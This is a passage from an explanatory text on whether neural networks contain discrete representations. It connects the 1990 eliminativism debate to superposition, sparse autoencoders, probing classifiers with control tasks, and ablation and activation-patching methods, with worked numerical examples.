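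Ramsey and colleagues also make a point that does not depend on the comparison. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a real kind, about whom we can generalise. Indefinitely many networks could store that information, but Ramsey and colleagues say that these networks have nothing in common that can be described in terms of units and weights. Strictly, the networks do share one thing, since the weights of each turn the code for "dogs have fur" into a high output, but saying so only restates how they behave.

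### Four ways to resist the conclusion

Paul Smolensky, whose account of connectionism the argument draws on, had reached a milder conclusion in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He held that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. He compared traditional models of the mind to classical mechanics and connectionist ones to quantum mechanics. Beliefs might then survive as approximate descriptions, much as the planets survived quantum mechanics. In a commentary on the paper, *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich replied that the consequences might be much more revolutionary than Smolensky suggested. The 1990 paper instead compares beliefs to caloric, the fluid that people once took heat to be, which vanished from physics. We can't tell which comparison fits until we know whether networks contain something enough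 like beliefs.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder responded by questioning what everyday psychology claims. Egan (1995) describes this type of defence in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. On this view, to say that someone believes something is to describe a pattern in their behaviour, not an inner cause of it. No discovery about inner causes could then show that people lack beliefs. But the question about Clouseau also loses its usual meaning, because both beliefs fit his behaviour equally well.

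Andy Clark argued that we can ask which belief caused an action, and answer, without finding a discrete item for each belief. On his view, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. This test works even if a network stores both beliefs in the same weights.

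Stich points out in *Do True Believers Exist?* that Clark's test fails for Clouseau. Even if Clouseau in fact relied on his belief about the train, without it he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train had no effect. Stich adds that such cases are common, because people often have several reasons for the same conclusion. To find out which belief Clouseau used, an investigator would have to observe the inference as it happened, which requires some way of telling the beliefs apart inside the system.

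Egan accepts that everyday psychology describes inner causes but denies that those causes must look discrete to a scientist working at a lower level. A geneticist can say that one gene causes sickle cell anaemia even if the gene's chemical structure is of no special interest to a biochemist. Similarly, a belief could be discrete in psychology without being a discrete part of a network. She also cites a simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it has no separate location.

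Egan identifies the missing step in the 1990 argument. A proposition might play a causal role even if it has no part of the network to itself. But she doesn't show that large networks contain states that can act separately. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out a hidden system of discrete encoding, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to find it.

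### Spread out or superposed

A state can lack a place of its own because it is spread over many places or because it shares its places with other states. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, use the term "local" for the simplest scheme, in which each entity has one unit. Being spread out makes little difference by itself, as a computer's memory shows. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over distant memory addresses, but an engineer who knows the addresses can erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues agree that the computer stores such a sentence discretely.

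Van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, argues that distribution is essentially superposition, in which the same resources represent several contents at once. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* notes that some classical models, which describe concepts as collections of smaller features, also fit his definition, so superposition is not unique to neural networks. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, the philosopher Daniel Haybron argued in 2000 that if there is a problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular items of stored information, it comes from superposition rather than distribution.

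### Three features in a plane

A network with only two neurons can carry three features. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120° between any two of them:

*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−½, 0.87), *c* = (−½, −0.87)

Each feature's readout is how far the activation extends along its direction (their dot product). When only *a* is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readouts are

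(1, −½, −½)

The two values of −½ are interference, since *b* and *c* are not active. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, gives the correct result, (1, 0, 0).

If *a* and *b* are both active, the activation is their sum, (½, 0.87), and the readouts are

(½, ½, −1)

After the ReLU, the readouts become (½, ½, 0). The network still has the right pair of features, but at half their strength. If *a* has strength 1 and *b* only 0.4, the readouts are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the ReLU removes *b*. If all three are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were active.

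The scheme therefore works only when features are rarely active together. If each is active 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together about 3 times in 10,000, or about 1 percent of the times when any feature is active.

Neither neuron belongs to a single feature, since the first responds to all three and the second to both *b* and *c*. Switching off the first neuron while *a* and *b* are active removes *a*, but it leaves the readout for *b* at 0.75 instead of the 1 it would have if *b* were active alone. Subtracting the direction *a* from the activation leaves exactly *b*. The features can therefore be separated by function even though they share neurons. When only *a* is active, we can also say that *a* affected the later computation and *b* did not.

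At least for active states, this is the kind of answer that Ramsey and colleagues said in 1990 a distributed network could not provide. They considered identifying beliefs with patterns of activation. In their Network A, "dogs have fur" produces activity of 21, 75, 73 and 12 percent in the four hidden units, and one could treat that pattern as the proposition's code. They objected that a network has at most one pattern at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs at once. Superposition weakens this objection, because a single pattern can contain several active features.

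Ramsey and colleagues also replied that beliefs last longer than activations. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about kangaroos, but an activation lasts only while the network processes the relevant input. Some critics suggested that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce the right activation. Ramsey and colleagues answered that all such dispositions rest on the same weights, so nothing in the network corresponds to one disposition acting while another stays idle. The three directions don't answer this objection, since they concern activations and not what the weights hold tacitly.

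### From three features to thousands

The *linear representation hypothesis* extends the example to large networks. It holds that each feature has a fixed direction, that the amount of the direction present gives the feature's strength, and that an activation *h* is roughly the sum of its active features:

*h* ≈ *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*f*ₙ

Here each *f* is a direction and each *s* is a strength. Word vectors provide some early evidence. Li and colleagues mention that one direction in the space of these vectors might correspond to gender, and another to the relation between a country and its capital. They also warn that simple counts of which words occur together already have roughly this structure. Linear directions in a network may therefore come from its data rather than from anything complicated the network does with it.

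A high-dimensional space can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane can. In 1,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size (1 divided by the square root of 1,000). But interference adds up when many features are active at once. With 64 such features active at strength 1, the error in each readout is typically about √64 × 0.03, or roughly a quarter of the strength of an active feature. The features must therefore be sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

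Researchers can't see the directions by inspecting neurons, so they look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the activations of another network. It turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, then tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

*z* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Here σ is a function, such as a ReLU, that keeps the strengths from being negative and sets most of them to zero. A learned feature is one entry in *z* together with the matching column of *W*₂, the direction that the entry contributes to the rebuilt activation *ĥ*. Training adjusts the weights to make this total small:

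‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α*L*(*z*)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises using too many features, and α sets the balance between them. A popular variant called TopK instead keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

SAEs have found many features that people can interpret, which is some evidence for the hidden encoding that, according to the 1990 paper, its critics had to produce. But the training objective only rewards describing the activations accurately using few features at a time. Many different descriptions might do that, and the objective doesn't take into account how the original network uses its activations.

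### Bigger dictionaries split their features

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has (its *dictionary* size), and this choice affects which features it finds. Imagine a language model that represents a poodle by adding a "dog" direction and a "poodle" direction at right angles to it, each at strength 1. A small SAE might learn both directions and rebuild the activation with a total strength of 2. A larger one has room for a separate feature that points halfway between them. It can then rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2 (about 1.41), using one active feature instead of two.

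Many SAEs use the sum of the strengths as the penalty *L*(*z*), so training would favour the single "poodle" feature, even though the model had added two directions. An even larger SAE could do the same for terriers and spaniels. The one feature for dogs would become several, and "dog" might no longer be active when the text was about a poodle.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leask and colleagues (2025) found that features vary with the size of the dictionary and concluded that SAE features are not canonical units of analysis. This finding supports the 1990 argument only a little. An activation that one SAE decomposes into "dog" plus "poodle" and another into "poodle" alone clearly has features, but whether "dog" was active or idle may depend on which SAE is used.

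### The same data, a different list

Even SAEs of the same size learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. They found similar differences in three language models. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses.

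Gerasimov and colleagues measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from the seventh layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Each SAE had 16,384 features and could use 64 at a time. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature within about 46° of it (a dot product of at least 0.7). Random directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles, so they are very unlikely to meet this threshold.

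On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but many features recurred in nearly every SAE and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The result doesn't contradict the 30 percent for Llama, because the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes.

The features that kept reappearing also mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from the rebuilt activations, put the result back into the model and measured how well it predicted the next token. Unstable features are active less often (0.18 percent of the time, against 0.44 percent for stable ones), so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still worsened the predictions much more.

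Unstable and stable features also differ in content. When a language model wrote short explanations of the features, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of those for unstable features and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of the explanations for unstable features and 32 percent of those for stable ones. Unstable features thus tend to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

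A plausible label doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study by Heap and colleagues, in which SAEs produced interpretable-looking features even for language models with random weights. A feature's reappearance in other SAEs is better evidence than a label, but it isn't conclusive, since every SAE has the same objective and could repeat the same mistake. Causal tests are needed to show whether the original network relies on a feature.

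The 1990 argument would be strongest if unstable features were just noise, because part of the activation would then contain no real items. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between SAEs has another source. The unstable features of different SAEs seem to occupy much the same region of activation space but divide it up differently, just as two surveyors' maps can agree about a field even if their grids are set at different angles and no lines match. A simple classifier trained to pick out unstable features in one SAE did almost as well on another.

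However, the region is fairly large. By one measure, the unstable features have an effective dimension of 59 to 65 percent of the whole space, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. The classifier also scored only about 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed features with false alarms. The evidence favors a shared region over pure noise, but it doesn't establish that every unstable feature is a different description of the same thing.

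### What the list leaves out

SAEs also leave some of each activation unexplained. Even if an SAE accounts for 90 percent of the variance, the typical error is about 32 percent as large as the activation's typical distance from its average, because variance is a squared quantity and √0.1 is about 0.32. The unexplained part might consist of rare features that the dictionary was too small to include, or it might have a structure that no short list of directions can capture.

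This residue supports neither side by itself. A critic of Ramsey and colleagues can't claim to have listed everything in the network, and Ramsey and colleagues couldn't infer from an incomplete list that the rest contains no items. The residue is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the listed features to explain a particular answer, because the unlisted part may also have contributed to that answer.

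### Features that are not single directions

Some features may not fit on such a list because they take more than one direction. In the network that learned to add modulo 113, each angle takes two, one for the cosine and one for the sine. At the frequency *k* = 14, the cosine is −0.77 for both 100 and 13, but the sine is 0.64 for 100 and −0.64 for 13. Neither direction alone distinguishes every number, but together they place the numbers around a circle.

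An SAE would have to cover that circle with separate directions. Suppose it has eight, evenly spaced, and can use only one at a time. A point midway between two of them is 22.5° from each, so the error is sin 22.5°, or 38 percent of the circle's radius. With 16 directions, the largest error falls to 20 percent. Each increase in the dictionary's size improves the description, so no number of features is a natural stopping point. The position of the first direction on the circle is also arbitrary.

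A single curved feature can therefore produce splitting, dependence on the seed and unexplained residue. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026) for a similar account, in which a concept that takes up several dimensions has several equally valid SAE descriptions. But flat circles can't fully explain the GPT-2 results. If the eight directions are rotated around the circle, each is still within 22.5° of one in the original set, which would count as a match under the 46° rule. The unstable features presumably come from regions with more dimensions, where the descriptions can differ more.

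Curved features are evidence against the simple form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is one direction. They give little support to the claim that a network contains no discrete items, because the angle for *k* = 14 has a definite value and can change while the angles for the other frequencies stay the same.

### No items, or no single correct list?

A network can contain discrete items even if there is no single correct list of them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows how this is possible using a simple circuit with four switches and a lamp. One component, *B*₁, is on if the first two switches are in the same position, and another, *B*₂, is on if the last two are. The lamp lights if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both on or both off.

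Someone else could describe the circuit with *D*₁, which is the same as *B*₁, and *D*₂, which is on if *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree. This description loses no information, because *B*₂ is the same as *D*₁ when *D*₂ is on and the opposite of *D*₁ when *D*₂ is off. "The last two switches match" is an item on the first list, but on the second it is only a relation between two items. Geiger and colleagues show that such a translation also preserves causal predictions, as long as it translates the interventions too. Which list looks more natural depends on which changes to the circuit one regards as basic.

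They also build a neural network that carries out the same computation without giving *B*₁ its own neuron. When each switch is either 0 or 1, one neuron is active only if the first switch is on and the second is off, and another is active only in the reverse case. *B*₁ is on when the two neurons are equally active. We can always tell whether the switches match from the two neurons together, but not from the first neuron's inactivity alone.

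The evidence from SAEs gives much more support to the claim that there is no single list of items than to the claim that there are no items. In GPT-2, many features recur in nearly every SAE, and removing them makes the model's predictions much worse. If Network A were typical of all networks, few features should have recurred. But how many features are on the list, and which ones, depends partly on researchers' choices, and some features may be circles or larger regions that a list of directions divides arbitrarily.

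This complicates everyday explanations. We assume there is one answer to which state acted, but for some features the answer may depend on which list of features we use. Sometimes we can avoid the problem by asking a coarser question. When a model processes a sentence about a poodle, a "dog" feature may be active in one SAE but not in another, even though both have some active feature related to dogs. For the finest distinctions, there may be no answer common to all good descriptions.

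A representation therefore doesn't need a part of the system to itself. None of the main tests for representation requires this, and in the example of three directions in a plane, the states share every neuron they use but still have separate effects. States that share neurons can also meet James Ward's requirement that a representation be able to occur by itself, since the feature *a* can be active without *b* or *c*.

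Belief is harder to defend than representation. The features that SAEs find mostly correspond to words, phrases and topics, whereas Clouseau believes a whole proposition. If a network's features for "hotel", "train" and "closed" were all active, we could not tell from that list whether the network had taken the hotel or the train to be closed. The 1990 argument was also about stored beliefs, and we can learn little about those from a list of activations. Edits to the weights of language models suggest that one can change some associations without much effect on others, but nobody has listed the propositions that a large model stores.

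## What does it show if information can be read out of a network?

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a network's activations, which researchers then label. To build a probe, researchers instead start with a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and train a small model to predict it from the activations. The property doesn't need its own neuron, because a probe can combine all the neurons, and the network doesn't need to be able to report it. Probes therefore seem well suited to finding hidden states, but it is less clear what a probe's success shows.

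### Training a probe

To test for parts of speech, researchers run a language model on sentences whose words people have already labelled. At each word they record the activation vector *h* and the correct label *y*. They then fit a classifier to these pairs, often

softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has a row of weights for each label, and *b* has a constant for each, so *Wh* + *b* gives one score per label. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the only labels were "noun" and "verb", and a word scored 2 for "noun" and 0 for "verb", the probability of "noun" would be 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88 percent.

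Training adjusts *W* and *b* until the correct labels get high probabilities, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on sentences it has not seen, because a classifier with enough weights could do well on the training sentences by memorising them. A classifier of this form is called a linear probe, since each score depends on how far *h* extends along one direction. Larger probes have one or more layers of neurons between the activations and the scores.

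### A perfect score for an idle neuron

Imagine a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1 at random. Its hidden layer has two neurons that copy the inputs, and its output depends on only one of them:

*h*₁ = *x*₁, *h*₂ = *x*₂

output = 1 × *h*₁ + 0 × *h*₂

A probe for *x*₂ that predicts 1 whenever *h*₂ is above ½ is always right, yet setting *h*₂ to 0, 1 or 500 doesn't change the output. A probe for *x*₁ is also always right, so probe accuracy doesn't distinguish the neuron that determines the output from the one that has no effect on it.

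A probe can succeed even when the network has no neuron for the property. Suppose we delete *h*₂ and use data in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ agree 90 percent of the time. A probe trained on *h*₁ alone will predict *x*₂ correctly 90 percent of the time, although the network keeps only *x*₁.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found unused information of this kind in trained networks. The networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one experiment, the researchers trained them only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in other sentences with about 80 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. In one type of network, the probe scored 82.8 percent, compared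 with 82.9 percent when the network had trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with, which already reflected how people use words in other texts. When the networks started with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 61 and 64 percent, which was still above chance. Again, it made little difference whether the training pairs had varied in tense.

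In an artificial version of the experiment, the networks' task was to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at random into half the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. When they made the networks smaller, performance on the task stayed the same but the probe did worse, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information it doesn't need.

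The experiments show that the networks didn't need the information, which is slightly weaker than showing that it had no effect on their output. A network trained only on past-tense verbs might still react to a present-tense one in some accidental way. To rule that out, a researcher would have to change the state and see whether the output changes.

Baker and colleagues give a similar example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat's brain may encode the texture of the walls in a form that a linear decoder can easily read, even though texture is irrelevant to finding the food. They add that the texture might become useful if the rat wanted to climb out. So a state that the system doesn't use now may be one it could use later, whereas nothing in the two-neuron network could ever use *x*₂.

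### Is the probe doing the work?

A large probe might compute the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. Stout had a similar worry about introspection, since looking for the image behind a word such as "wealth" may produce the image. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe could do by itself.

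They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 they used for parts of speech. If "cat" drew tag 17, it had tag 17 in every sentence. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the figures are percentages.

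| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe in the table gained a tenth of a point on parts of speech, but it could also memorise nearly all the random tags. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that ELMo, rather than the probe, had computed the parts of speech. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3 percent).

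A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but its selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, and that the probe used this to guess parts of speech. They also ran a network with random weights on ELMo's initial word vectors. The linear probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy on this network, with a selectivity of 20.6 points. So even quite high selectivity doesn't show that a network learned the property in training.

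Critics have questioned what a control task controls for. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language is partly a matter of having memorised its words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method of probing a language model by prompting it scored 74.5 percent on random tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested otherwise. Each word's random tag is fixed, so activations that identify the word already contain the information needed to look up its tag.

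*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces probe accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already had the activations, so a probe's complexity counts against it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should consider accuracy and complexity together, because either alone can mislead.

Most of these results concern ELMo and other networks that are now obsolete, but researchers have adapted control tasks to newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state occurred. One of the study's controls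 therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position, so that only a state's position can help predict its label.

The study scores each probe by how often it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. All 50 probes at the main layers it examined beat the control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences ten times. Its control probes for one task scored between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, where chance is 50, while the real probes were right almost every time.

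*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of AI models, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property. That is reasonable if "encode" means only "carry in a readable form". In the two-neuron network, the probe for *x*₂ would get 100 percent on the real labels and about 50 percent on shuffled ones, the highest selectivity one can expect for a property with two equally common values. But the network would still not use *x*₂. Control tasks test whether the probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the activations. Whatever labels are chosen, they can't show what the rest of the network does with the state.

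### Why processing cannot add information

A network's weights stay the same from one sentence to the next, so anything the activations reveal about a particular sentence must already have been in the sentence. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. If *T* is the property of interest, *R* is some data and *c* is any fixed way of processing the data, then

*I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) ≤ *I*(*T*; *R*)

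where *I* is mutual information. Processing can lose information about *T* but can't add any.

Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, a language model from Google. They assume that no two sentences give the same activations, so someone with unlimited resources could work back from the activations to the sentence. BERT therefore loses no information either, and its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. We know this before training any probe, so a probe can't measure how much grammatical information BERT has added.

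A probe puts a lower limit on how much information a network's activations carry. In Pimentel and colleagues' English texts, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe that read BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits about parts of speech. But a probe that read only a fixed vector for each word, the same in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39 bits. BERT's use of context therefore added only 0.16 bits to what the probe could extract. Most words don't need that context, but some do, such as "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "I love you".

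Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe they can train, however large, because a better probe gives a tighter limit on how much there is. Hewitt and Liang prefer selective probes, but most of the disagreement disappears if we use different probes for different questions. A large probe is better for finding out whether the information is there at all, while a small one is better for finding out whether it is in a form that is easy to use, which processing can change.

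Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure for this second question. They first specify a set *V* of prediction methods that a reader can use, such as all linear probes. The usable information that *X* carries about *Y* is the amount by which *X* reduces the reader's uncertainty:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

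Here *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest average uncertainty about *Y* that any method in *V* can achieve without seeing *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest that any can achieve with *X*. If *V* contains every possible method, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. Decrypting a message creates usable information for a reader who can't break the code, but it doesn't increase the ordinary mutual information.

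A small network can do the same. Suppose *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each 0 or 1 at random, and we want to know whether they match. The two neurons together settle the question, so they carry 1 bit about it. But a linear probe can't extract any of it. Whatever weight it puts on *h*₁ helps when *h*₂ is 1 and hurts equally when *h*₂ is 0, so it does best by always giving a match a probability of 50 percent. Now add a third neuron, *h*₃, which is 1 only when both the others are. The expression

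1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 2*h*₃

equals 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. The usable information for a linear probe has gone from 0 bits to 1, although *h*₃ follows from the other two neurons and has told us nothing new.

This is why Li and colleagues compare the activations with the input, and count a network as having learned a property only if an equally simple probe couldn't read it directly from the input. The network that copied *x*₂ fails this test because *x*₂ was just as easy to read from the input. The network that computes *h*₃ passes because a linear probe couldn't detect from the inputs whether they matched.

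### Explicit to whom?

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed that information is explicit to the extent that a system can extract it with little computation. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3,125" stand for the same number, but most people have to do some work to get the number from the phrase. "The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" also stands for 5, but even less explicitly. Someone who had memorised the powers of 5 would recognise both roots almost at once, so the same expression can be more explicit for one reader than for another.

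Kirsh also suggested a definite test for whether information is explicit. On this test, the system must be able to extract the information in constant time, meaning that the time doesn't grow with the size of whatever carries it. For example, reading the first word of a list takes no longer when the list is long, but finding the longest word takes more time as the list grows.

The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley objected in 1995 that this test is far too strict, because it would exclude almost every sentence of ordinary language, since longer sentences generally take longer to understand. Yet written sentences are among the clearest examples of explicit information. Hadley also said that our ordinary use of "explicit" and "implicit" was less confused than Kirsh had claimed, and offered definitions that kept most of it.

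Hadley's objection is stronger against the strict test than against the idea behind it. We can say that an ordinary sentence makes its content more explicit than a coded message does, without choosing a point at which information becomes explicit. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) similarly treats explicitness as a matter of degree, but also places a requirement on the structure that carries the information.

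On this view, whether information is implicit in a state depends on what reads it. Whether two neurons match is implicit in *h*₁ and *h*₂ for a linear probe, but explicit for a reader that can compare them in one step. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) similarly calls usable information "observer-relative". Stout used "implicit" in a different sense, but his reader of Gray's *Elegy* might also be said to have the rest of the poem in a form that takes some work to unfold.

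Whether a state is a representation depends on what the rest of the network can extract from it, not on what a researcher's probe can. A linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for part of the network, because a neuron in the next layer usually begins by weighting and adding activations, as the probe does, and so could extract roughly the same information. But nothing guarantees that any neuron has the right weights. The probe learned its weights from labels that people supplied, and the network's own training may never have favored similar ones.

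Information can also be explicit in this sense without being accessible to the person or system that has it. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner distinguishes representations *in* a system from representations *for* the system, and observes that we can never become conscious of most of what our visual system processes.

### Decoding brains

Neuroscientists face the same problem with decoding, in which they train classifiers to predict what a person is seeing from their brain activity. Baker and colleagues note that a decoding study may show only that neural activity correlates with a stimulus, whereas calling the activity a representation implies that later brain regions use the information. Linear decoding also shows that simple operations could extract the information. Partly for this reason, researchers say that neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects,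 represent what kind of object an animal is looking at.

For a brain, the experimenter's data often differ more from what the next stage of processing receives than they do for a language model. Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow and oxygen, and each measurement covers many thousands of neurons. A decoder can combine these measurements across a whole region. No neuron receives that combination, so the decoder may succeed with a pattern that nothing in the brain uses. It may also miss differences between neighbouring neurons that the next region relies on. With a language model, researchers can at least record the same numbers the next layer receives.

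### When a probe fails

A failed probe doesn't show that information is absent. The linear probe couldn't tell from *h*₁ and *h*₂ whether they matched, although the two together determine the answer. Hewitt and Liang found a milder case in ELMo. Probes with a hidden layer were better than linear ones at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where "rental" could be mistaken for an adjective or a noun. Some of that gain may reflect the larger probes' greater capacity, but some of the information may have been in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

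A probe may also miss information because of how it was trained. For Turkish, Pimentel and colleagues' probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech when it used BERT's activations, but only 0.23 bits when it used the fixed word vectors. On their assumptions, BERT's activations can't contain less information than the fixed vectors, because one could in principle identify the word from the activations and then look up its vector. Their probe hadn't learned to do this from about 38,000 words of training text. Researchers may also look in the wrong layer, or test for a property that doesn't match the distinctions the network makes.

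Nevertheless, Ravichander and colleagues say that a negative result can mean more than a positive one. If the later layers can extract a property from some state, a probe with the same structure as those layers could extract it too, given the right weights. If such a probe fails despite plenty of training data, that is some evidence that the later layers don't use the property. *Refit the Probe* reports a modest check of this kind. In one case where a linear probe had scored only 56 percent, a probe with a hidden layer scored 52.5 percent. This makes it less likely that the information was there in a slightly more complicated form, but it doesn't rule out a form that neither probe could read.

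Probes of activations can't detect tacit information, because researchers can only train a probe for a property that varies between inputs. They can train a probe for the sum of two numbers in the network that adds modulo 113, because the sum varies. But the trigonometric identity that the network executes holds for every pair of numbers, so every example would have the same label, and a probe that ignored the activations and always output "yes" would be right every time. The fact that spiders have eight legs presents the same problem, because it is also true whatever the input.

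## What does it show if changing a state changes the output?

A probe can read a neuron with perfect accuracy even if that neuron has no effect on the network's output. To find out whether the network uses a state, researchers change the state while the network runs and check whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the network probably wasn't using the state, at least on those inputs. If it does, the state has some influence on the output, but it could have that influence without representing anything.

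### Deleting, exchanging and adding

Let *a*(*x*) be the state under test when the network receives the input *x*, *b*(*x*) the other activations at the same point in the network, and *g* the function the network then applies to both. The normal output is *g*(*a*(*x*), *b*(*x*)).

*Ablation* removes the state. Zero ablation sets it to 0, while mean ablation sets it to *ā*, its average over many inputs:

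*g*(0, *b*(*x*)) or *g*(*ā*, *b*(*x*))

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results. Suppose a network labels words as nouns or verbs, and one neuron, whose activity is 5 for every input, adds that activity to the score for "noun". Setting the activity to zero lowers the score by 5 every time, but setting it to its mean changes nothing, because the mean is also 5.

*Activation patching* replaces the state with the value it has on another input. Researchers run the network on a source input *x*′, save the state, and insert it while the network processes the base input *x*:

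*g*(*a*(*x*′), *b*(*x*))

Causal tracing, which Meng's group used on the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, is a version of this. Geiger and colleagues call the operation an *interchange intervention*. Unlike zero ablation, it always inserts a value that the network itself produces, although there may be no input that produces both *a*(*x*′) and *b*(*x*).

Researchers can also fix a state at a chosen value or add a vector to it. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fixed the neuron that tracked whether an Amazon review was favourable. Human readers judged the network's continuations of reviews to be negative when the neuron was set to 0 and positive when it was set to 1. The neuron influenced the tone of the whole text without determining which character came next.

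### Influence without content

The neuron that stays at 5 acts as a bias. Raising it to 10 would make the network classify more words as nouns. But its value carries no information about any particular word, so it can't misrepresent one.

Changing the scale can also alter the output without adding any content. If the scores for "noun" and "verb" are 2 and 0, the probability of "noun" is 88 percent. Halving both scores lowers it to 73 percent, though the word and the ranking of the labels stay the same.

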